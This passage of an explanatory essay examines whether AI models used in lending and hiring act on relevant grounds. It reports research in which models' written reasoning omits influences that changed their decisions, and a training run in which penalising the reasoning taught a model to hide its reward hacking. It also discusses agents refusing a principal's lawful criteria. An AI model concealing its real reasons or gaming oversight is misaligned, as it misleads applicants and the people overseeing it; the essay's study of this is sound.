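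In the opening example, the first lender could recover its lost $20,000 by charging each of its 910 good borrowers about $22 more. A contractualist, or anyone who holds the weak duty, would probably put the 440 good borrowers who would otherwise get no loan ahead of the 470 who would pay a little more.

The second lender is a harder case for defenders of the strict duty. If it stops lending, 470 good borrowers lose their loans, and the people with old cars are still refused, though no longer because of their cars. The newer-car owners could also make nearly the same complaint as our applicant, that the lender refused them because of how other people, with other cars, repay their debts.

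It also matters who is made worse off. In Washington, homeowners with excellent credit paid more, but most could afford an extra $100 a year. In Chile, those who lost access to credit were often poor people who had paid all their bills. Those made worse off by ban the box included black men with no criminal record. Agan and Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, suggest combining the policy with measures such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records, which would shift some of the burden from other applicants to taxpayers.

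Using strange factors also has drawbacks that default rates don't measure. Berg and colleagues expect that if lenders judged people by their phones and email addresses, people would worry about how everything they did online might look to a lender. Some could spend money on a better phone or a paid email account, which would also make the factor less informative. Excluding such factors would spare everyone this trouble, including people who have never been refused a loan.

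## Are the reasons an AI model gives the reasons it acted on?

A lender can stop a four-factor scoring model from counting the age of a car by deleting one column of data. A lender that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may have no column to delete, because it can give the model the whole file, including bank statements, an employer's letter and the applicant's account of why they need the money. Anything in the file could affect the decision, such as a passing remark about an old car or the applicant's spelling.

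If the lender asks the model why it refused our applicant, it will write a few clear sentences about income and credit history for the refusal letter, and they may be accurate. But writing a plausible explanation is a different task from making the decision, so the model can give reasons that didn't affect the outcome without anyone intending it to. US lenders would still have a legal duty to give applicants accurate reasons, but they might not know whether the model's reasons were accurate.

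Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A lender could keep and check this text, even if the applicant sees only the letter. But the model wrote this text too, and it can have the same gaps as the letter, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

### Changing one detail

Researchers usually test explanations by changing only one detail and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions that detail.

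Suppose our lender takes 1,000 past applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that the car is four years old in one and fourteen in the other. The model decides all 2,000 and explains each decision.

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved both versions | 780 |
| Refused both versions | 150 |
| Approved only the version with the newer car | 55 |
| Approved only the version with the older car | 15 |

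The approval rates are:

Newer car: (780 + 55) / 1,000 = 83.5%

Older car: (780 + 15) / 1,000 = 79.5%

Some of the 70 reversals are probably due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. But chance should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. It would produce a split as uneven as 55 to 15 only a few times in a million, so the car almost certainly matters.

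The lender then reads the pair of explanations for each of those 70 applications. If only seven pairs cite the car, the model has left it out 90% of the time.

This is good evidence about the model in general, but weaker evidence about any one applicant. The model approved 55 people only with a newer car and 15 only with an older one, and those 15 reversals seem to be due to chance. If chance also accounts for 15 of the 55, the car made the difference for the other 40, so any one of the 55 can be about 73% sure (40/55) that it made the difference for them. The lender could learn more by running both versions of that person's file a hundred times.

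Changing only one detail is harder than it looks. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports five models' salary estimates for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. But the versions also differed in wording, so the same administrator might be "understanding" in one and "technical" in the other. A smaller test of four models used identical wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version raised the estimate in three of them when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Part of the apparent gender effect therefore came from the adjectives.

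### Hints in exam questions

Much of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can easily plant an influence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic adapted this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions for two models that reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1's about 39%. Further training on difficult problems raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The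 Decoder.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The share of influential hints that they mentioned varied by model, from 39.7% to 89.9%. Even the highest rate would be a problem for a lender. If the age of a car changed 10,000 decisions and the explanations mentioned it 89.9% of the time, about 1,000 applicants would get explanations that left it out.

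How often the models' reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint. Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned only 53.9% of the hints that could lead a model to agree with somebody's opinion. A loan file can easily contain such a hint, for example a note in which a branch manager reports a bad feeling about the applicant.

One objection is that these hints are unusually easy to use without writing anything down. A model doing a long calculation may need to write out the steps, so its reasoning could be a much better guide to how it reached the answer. That seems plausible for a difficult proof, but deciding that somebody's old car makes them a worse risk takes no calculation.

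### Job and loan applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on a more realistic decision: whether to interview the people described in a set of résumés. They changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and told the models not to discriminate. Telling them this worked well when the instructions were simple. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring black candidates over white ones and women over men.

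The researchers searched the explanations for any mention of race or sex, had another model check them too, and found none. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. Changing the name had reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and none of its reasoning for these mentioned race or sex either.

A rejected white man in this experiment would have received an explanation about his skills or experience. He might have accepted it as relevant and spent months getting another qualification, even though he would not have been rejected under a different name.

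Karvonen and Marks knew which influences they were looking for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that nobody had thought of. They had one language model read a few applications and suggest details that might affect a decision. Their software then wrote versions of each application with and without each detail and compared the tested model's decisions. It reported a detail only if the detail shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of its explanations for decisions that differed between the two versions.

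They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. These were the unmentioned influences they found in 2,500 invented loan applications:

| What the models favoured | Models affected | Effect on approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicants | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
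| Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations. In the rejection, it said the ratio was too serious a problem to overcome. In the approval, it said the applicant's other strengths outweighed the ratio. Most people would accept this ratio as a ground for a loan decision, so a regulator who read either explanation alone would have no reason to object.

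Formal tone is the most interesting result here because it is much like the age of a car. It isn't a protected trait, so an audit for discrimination could easily miss it, and many applicants would consider it irrelevant. The lender that used car age could at least reply that it predicted default. A formal tone might predict default too, since customers of the German furniture shop who mistyped their email addresses defaulted more often. But nobody had fitted these general-purpose models to the lender's repayment records, so a lender using one wouldn't know whether tone was statistically relevant.

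Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions. They accept that some of these influences may be legitimate criteria that the models did not mention, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether a lender should consider a borrower's English.

To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular details and to leave this out of its reasoning. The method caught 85% of these planted influences. It can still miss an influence that the first model doesn't suggest, and its changes may alter more than the intended detail.

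xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographic details far more often than the other models. In its reasoning about loans, it sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, so their method could miss such a detail even if it changed the decision. In that case, a lender that read the reasoning might wrongly believe the detail had no effect.

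The models in these hiring and lending tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced them, or they may be better at writing explanations that fit whatever they decided. A lender can't assume either without testing the model it uses.

### Penalising the explanation

A developer might try to solve the problem by training a model to give only good reasons. Google has some evidence of how this can go wrong. Models in training sometimes learn *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

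Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

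If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start:

Start: 100 shortcuts, 11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned

End: 126 shortcuts, 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned

So the unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Somebody who only counted suspicious words would have thought that the model was improving.

This was a small training run that wasn't part of any model Google released, and it involved shortcuts rather than decisions about people. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

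The same thing could happen to a lender that trained a model to explain itself acceptably. Suppose the model gets one point for each correct prediction and loses points whenever its explanation mentions a car. Using the car raises its correct predictions from 80 to 82 in every 100, and mentioning it costs 5 points per 100 decisions:

| What the model does | Points per 100 decisions |
|---|---|
| Uses the car and mentions it | 82 − 5 = 77 |
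| Ignores the car | 80 |
| Uses the car without mentioning it | 82 |

Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, which here is using the car without mentioning it. If the model never tried that, it might learn to ignore the car instead, because the penalty makes ignoring the car score better than mentioning it. The lender couldn't tell from the explanations which had happened, because they wouldn't mention the car in either case.

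A lender that had read Kiviat's survey could go further and train its model to cite only factors that most people accept, such as missed payments. Every letter would then give a reason that the applicant was likely to recognize as relevant. This could make the lender seem much more legitimate, even though it still decided on the same grounds as before. To change those grounds, the training would have to score the decisions themselves, for instance by penalising the model when it refuses one version of a file and approves another that differs only in the car.

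Some models may also be able to choose what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their chains of thought. A high score makes a model's chain of thought weaker evidence that it has included all its reasons, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

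### People misreport their reasons too

Loan officers and hiring managers don't always know or report why they made a decision. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

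A later experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen is closer to the case of the two debt ratios. Participants assessed a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one of them streetwise and the other well educated. They tended to judge whichever quality the man had to be more important for the job. They could then prefer him on grounds that seemed relevant, though his sex had influenced which grounds they chose.

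Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Probably few of those employers would give the name as their reason.

So it would be unfair to reject language models because their explanations are unreliable and then trust a loan officer's explanation without checking it. One allegation against Earnest, the student loan company, was that employees picked the wrong reason from a menu.

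But a lender can give a model two versions of an application that differ only in the applicant's car, and the first won't affect the decision on the second unless the lender lets it. A loan officer would probably notice the repetition. Researchers who study hiring avoid this problem by sending matched applications to many employers, which shows how employers behave on average but rarely why one of them rejected a particular person.

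A lender that replaced its loan officers with a model and tested the model properly could end up knowing more about why it approves or rejects applicants than it did before. If the lender only read the model's explanations, it might know less, and any hidden influence would affect every applicant instead of only those who happened to get a certain officer. The problem would be worse if many lenders used the same model.

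### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads a file. These don't depend on what the model later writes, and they often encode a concept such as sex or race in a fairly simple way.

Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce the gaps in interview rates. They recorded a model's average activations for text about black people and for text about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they could measure any new text along it. If the averages along this direction were 4 for one group and 2 for the other, they would set the measurement to the midpoint, 3, for every candidate, so that the model could no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. They did the same for sex.

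This brought the gaps down to typically under 1 percentage point, and never above 2.5, where instructions not to discriminate had failed. It also worked when the résumé revealed race only indirectly. Some models had favoured candidates with ties to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over candidates with ties to Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names from the résumés wouldn't have prevented that. The change also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

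The experiment also provides evidence about which reasons the model acted on. If altering the model's internal representation of race changes its decisions, race was probably affecting them, whatever reasons it gave. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes other research that used activations to check when models decide. It found models settling on an answer early and then continuing to write reasoning as if the question were still open.

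However, this kind of inspection requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could alter only the models that anyone can download, not the commercial ones they tested, such as GPT-4o. A lender that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to inspect it. Researchers also have to know which concept to look for, as they do when they change a detail in the file. A search for race and sex won't reveal that the model prefers formal writing.

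A concept inside a model also may not match a factor people would want to allow or forbid. Suppose a model has a concept like "short of money", and both missed payments and an old car contribute to it. Suppressing this concept would stop the model from counting the car, but it could also remove much of the effect of the missed payments, which most people think a lender should consider. Even if researchers could separate the two and measure exactly how much the car counted against our applicant, they would still not know whether it should count.

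## How could an AI agent be held to relevant grounds?

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching for information, reading files and sending messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. A principal might have an agent screen job applicants, choose suppliers, handle insurance claims or recommend which grants to cut. These tasks involve decisions about other people, who may never find out that an agent was used.

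If the car-age lender told an agent only to "approve reliable borrowers", the agent would in effect choose which facts counted as signs of reliability. A lender can at least try to defend a ground it chose, but defending one that no person chose is harder.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

When US officials ended humanities grants en masse in April 2025, they left an unusually detailed record of how they let ChatGPT decide what separated acceptable grants from unacceptable ones. ChatGPT answered one question at a time and a person copied its answers into a spreadsheet, so it wasn't acting as an agent. An agent could now copy the answers and send the termination letters itself.

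In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed how the endowment's grants were reviewed from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Presidential orders had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the endowment rated its grants for connections to DEI. Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, then used ChatGPT to look for such connections in grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his DOGE colleague read the grant applications.

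ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had flagged a grant solely because the grant concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

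The label came from the president's orders, Fox wrote the question, and ChatGPT's answers determined in practice what the label covered. The law that created the endowment authorises it to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. Officials counted against projects something that Congress had listed in their favour, so the ground fails Williams's purpose test badly.

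The grantees couldn't see any of this. One version of the termination letter cited the president's agenda, new funding priorities and a failure to comply with the terms of the grant, although nobody had found that particular grantees had broken those terms. It invited them to write with "only urgent questions". The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the letters, didn't know about ChatGPT either. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, and its staff refused. After the grantees sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed how the grants were chosen for termination. ChatGPT's role emerged only after the court ordered the government to produce more documents.

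McMahon didn't let the government blame ChatGPT, holding that a model's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them. But she also accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. Officials could presumably choose to favor military history from now on, even if a historian of poetry considered that preference irrelevant.

### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

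The cancelled grants were fairly easy to trace to ChatGPT's answers once the spreadsheets came out. But in hiring, the parties may disagree about whether software took part in the decision.

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use software from Workday, and that all of them rejected him. He alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. An order in his case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature picks out the skills in a job posting and in an applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it on or off.

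Nearly everyone would accept that an applicant's skills are relevant to a job, but a score presented as a measure of skills can depend on unacceptable grounds if the software fails to recognise some of those skills. Suppose a posting asks for experience with spreadsheets, and an older applicant's résumé lists a program that few people have used since the 1990s. If the software doesn't recognise the name, it rates the applicant a poor match, and they lose out because of when they learned the skill. The employer sees only the word "low". No court has found that Workday's software does this.

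Mobley also alleges that a second tool can learn which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommend fewer of their members. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. If a tool worked as Mobley alleges, it would base its recommendations on a ground that the employer had never stated and might sincerely deny.

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty, who could then join his age claim. Workday had objected that its software doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. The judge replied that Mobley's claim doesn't depend on automatic rejections, because he alleges that the software was "participating in the decision-making process". More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to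 break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of its members and describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

The lack of evidence is a problem for the plaintiffs, but it also shows how little applicants can find out. Their declarations cover about 600 employers, of which 112 had turned on a disputed feature. Applicants couldn't tell which 112 from an ordinary rejection email. Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because someone whose chance of an interview fell from 4% to 2% would mostly get rejections or silence either way.

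The judge will hear both sides in March 2027. Workday has argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. The judge ruled that it does, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court eventually sides with Workday on this, the age claim could fail without anyone deciding what the scores were based on.

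### Setting the grounds first

The most obvious safeguard is to make the principal list the permitted factors before the agent opens any files. Somebody would then have to propose the age of the car as a factor and defend it, as they would on a committee. A similar requirement might have made Fox notice that he didn't know what he was asking ChatGPT to find.

The list works only if its items are narrow. "Financial stability" would let the agent consider the car again, and "skills" could let it consider the applicant's age. "Payments missed in the last two years" leaves much less to interpretation. But a narrow list leaves out unusual facts that a good loan officer would consider, such as a signed contract for a better job starting next month. It also doesn't stop a principal from listing a bad ground.

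An agent that has read a whole file may also react to things that aren't on the list. The lender could prevent some of this by having one agent read the documents and fill in a short form, and a second agent decide from the form alone. The second agent couldn't react to the applicant's spelling or religion, because it would never see them. The first could still influence the decision by describing one person's earnings as "variable" and another's identical earnings as "unstable", so the form should use numbers wherever possible. Splitting the work doesn't prevent the use of proxies, since garage bills on the form could still stand in for the car.

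### Checking what the agent did

Testing pairs of files that differ in one detail can reveal some of the remaining influences. For an agent, the test has to cover the whole task, not only the final decision. Suppose an agent searches court records for a loan applicant's debts only if the applicant has an old car. It finds an unpaid debt and refuses the loan. The debt is real, unpaid debts are on the list of permitted factors, and most people would accept them as relevant. But an applicant with the same debt and a newer car would have got the loan, because the agent wouldn't have searched the records.

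Rare influences also require large tests. If a detail changes one decision in 100, the chance that a test with 100 pairs of files finds no change at all is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 500 pairs it falls below 1%. The lender would need a test that large for every detail it was worried about, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

A log of the agent's actions would help with the court records. The software that runs an agent can record every search it makes and every file it opens, and this log is more trustworthy than the model's own account because the model doesn't write it. It would show that the agent had looked up debts only for owners of old cars, but not which facts in a file it opened had changed the decision. The log is also of little use to applicants if they can't get it, as the grantees found with the spreadsheets.

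Before refusing anyone, the agent could send them the facts it was relying on and ask whether it had missed anything. Our applicant could reply with proof of savings. An agent can send a question and read the answer for very little money, so the cost of collecting better information is a weaker excuse for relying on a crude factor like the car than it would be if the lender's staff had to make every enquiry themselves.

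However, people can respond only to the grounds they are told about, and the way they write their reply may also influence the agent. Some of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, so an applicant who replied with a hurried note from a phone might harm their own case.

The lender could also require the agent to stop and consult a person whenever it would rely on a factor that isn't on the list. This should work for factors the agent identifies, like the contract for a better job, but it won't catch an influence that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. The person also needs enough time and authority to disagree. If an agent handles 10,000 applications a week and refers 5% of them, reviewing those for ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, and a short-staffed lender may be tempted to approve whatever the agent suggests. The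 acting chairman of the humanities endowment read some of ChatGPT's explanations and objected to them, but DOGE's staff had the final say.

### Terms that everyone would accept

These safeguards can enforce a list of grounds, but they don't determine which grounds belong on it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should try to work out what the people affected by a decision would agree to, using as much effort as the case deserves.

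Levine and colleagues base their contractualism on mutual benefit, where people agree to an arrangement because each expects to do better under it than without it. Scanlon instead asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, though Levine and colleagues think much of their approach would work with his standard too.

Ideally everyone affected would meet and negotiate, but this is rarely practical. Levine and colleagues describe easier substitutes. An agent could simulate the negotiation, using what it knows about each person's interests, or it could apply a rule from an earlier agreement. Our lender might convene a panel of real borrowers to discuss cars, have its agent simulate that discussion, or give the agent a standing rule about which possessions count. The agent would normally apply the rule, and would simulate a negotiation when a case was unusual or a lot was at stake.

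One of the ways they make this precise is with the *Nash bargaining solution* from game theory. It picks the arrangement with the highest product of everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement. If Δuᵢ is the gain to person *i*, the agent looks for the arrangement that maximises:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Finding the best arrangement takes effort, so the agent chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the effort of using it.

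Here is how three rules about cars might compare, with invented gains for each group:

| Rule | Lender | Owners of newer cars | Owners of old cars | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the car | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the car | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| Ask about savings instead | 8 | 6 | 3 | 144 |

Asking about savings does best. Counting the car scores zero because the owners of old cars get nothing, and no gain to anyone else can make up for that.

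Our applicant would like this result, but it depends on who counts as a party. Suppose we add people who never repay their debts as a fourth party. Any rule that refuses them gives them a gain of zero, so all three products become zero and we can no longer use the formula to choose between the rules. The non-payers have a veto, much as they did under actual recognition. Somebody has to decide that owners of old cars are a separate party and non-payers aren't, which is very close to deciding which differences between people are relevant.

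A defender could answer that people should bargain over the rule before they know whether they will be able to repay, when everyone can expect to gain something. That would solve the problem with the zeros but would move the imagined agreement further from anything the actual applicant would accept.

Measuring gains against having no agreement also favours people who can easily walk away. Someone who can't borrow anywhere else gains from almost any loan, so they might agree to let the lender read their text messages. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, but a desperate borrower might agree without any of these.

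The study tested whether models could reason in this way on 240 invented situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when nobody can reach the colleague who owns it. In half of the situations, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the other half the benefit was small and went only to the rule-breaker. Models told to follow rules did well when the rule was appropriate and much worse when it wasn't. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Models told to choose a method first were usually accurate and produced an amount of text between the other two.

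This shows that models can follow the method, at least in short examples. It is weaker evidence that the method gives the right answers, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based those for the hard cases on what a simulated negotiation would produce. The hard cases also had a solution that benefited everyone, while a lender often has to disappoint someone. Levine and colleagues want future tests to cover a wider range of moral trade-offs.

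If a lender's agent simulated a negotiation with our applicant, the same model would write both sides. It could invent an applicant who accepted the car as a reasonable ground for the decision, and the lender would then have a record of an agreement that no real borrower had made. Asking some real owners of old cars would be a useful check.

### A lawful but odd instruction

Sometimes it is clear who chose the ground. Suppose the lender openly tells its agent to refuse anyone whose car is more than twelve years old. The rule is lawful, and the agent could apply it, question it or refuse to use it.

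There is a good case for leaving the choice to the principal and the law. The lender is responsible for its decisions, and courts, regulators and customers can put pressure on it. If agents rejected every lawful criterion they judged irrelevant, they would impose their developers' view of relevance on everyone who used them. People disagree about what is relevant, as Kiviat's respondents did about how often someone had moved house. Lenders may not be the best judges of what is fair to borrowers, but a handful of AI companies would have even less of a mandate to decide that for every lender.

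Developers' published guidance for their models seems broadly to follow this approach. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and to be less trusting the more harm an instruction could do. It also asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to balance the interests of the people involved in a decision in light of widely shared values, the law and the developer's instructions, and not to discriminate by protected traits unless the law requires it. Neither document clearly gives our applicant a right to be judged on relevant grounds. The age of a car isn't a protected trait, and the lender would deny that refusing someone a loan harms them in Anthropic's sense.

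Levine and colleagues think an agent should be "reasonably steerable", meaning it follows its principal's preferences within limits, such as not causing others severe or permanent harm. Refusing one loan would probably fall within those limits.

Legal remedies can be slow or unavailable. The grantees waited about thirteen months for a final ruling, although the judge paused the terminations in the meantime. Our applicant has no general right to sue over a decision made on an irrelevant ground.

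Even if the lender chooses the criterion, the agent doesn't have to help disguise it. The agent could apply the rule about cars and still refuse to write a letter that blames the applicant's income. It could also tell the lender that savings might predict default just as well. Neither would burden an honest lender much, and the applicant would at least learn the real reason. Letting the agent refuse to apply the rule is harder to justify unless the rule is illegal or would do serious harm, particularly while nobody can reliably check the agent's judgement of relevance.

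### One model, many principals

The argument for deferring to principals applies only to grounds they have chosen. If a lender asks for "reliable borrowers" and its agent favours applicants who write formal letters, the lender hasn't made a judgement about formality. An applicant can object to that preference without challenging the lender's right to set its own criteria, and the lender might be just as annoyed to discover it.

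Such quirks can also do more damage than a principal's own odd rules. If ten lenders give vague instructions to agents that run on the same model, all ten may favour applicants who write formal letters, which could produce the market-wide exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman.

Many firms can share one system. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and it told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The 1.1 billion figure appears to include rejections by people who used no AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of any model. Workday argues that its customers' decisions have too little in common for one lawsuit, because each customer configures the AI features for itself. Detailed instructions from each employer should leave less for a shared model to decide,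 unless the employers all copy the same instructions.

By testing its own agent, a lender could learn that formal letters do better, but it may not be able to learn that every other lender is rejecting the same people. The model's developer, or a regulator that could collect results from many firms, is in a much better position to look for this.
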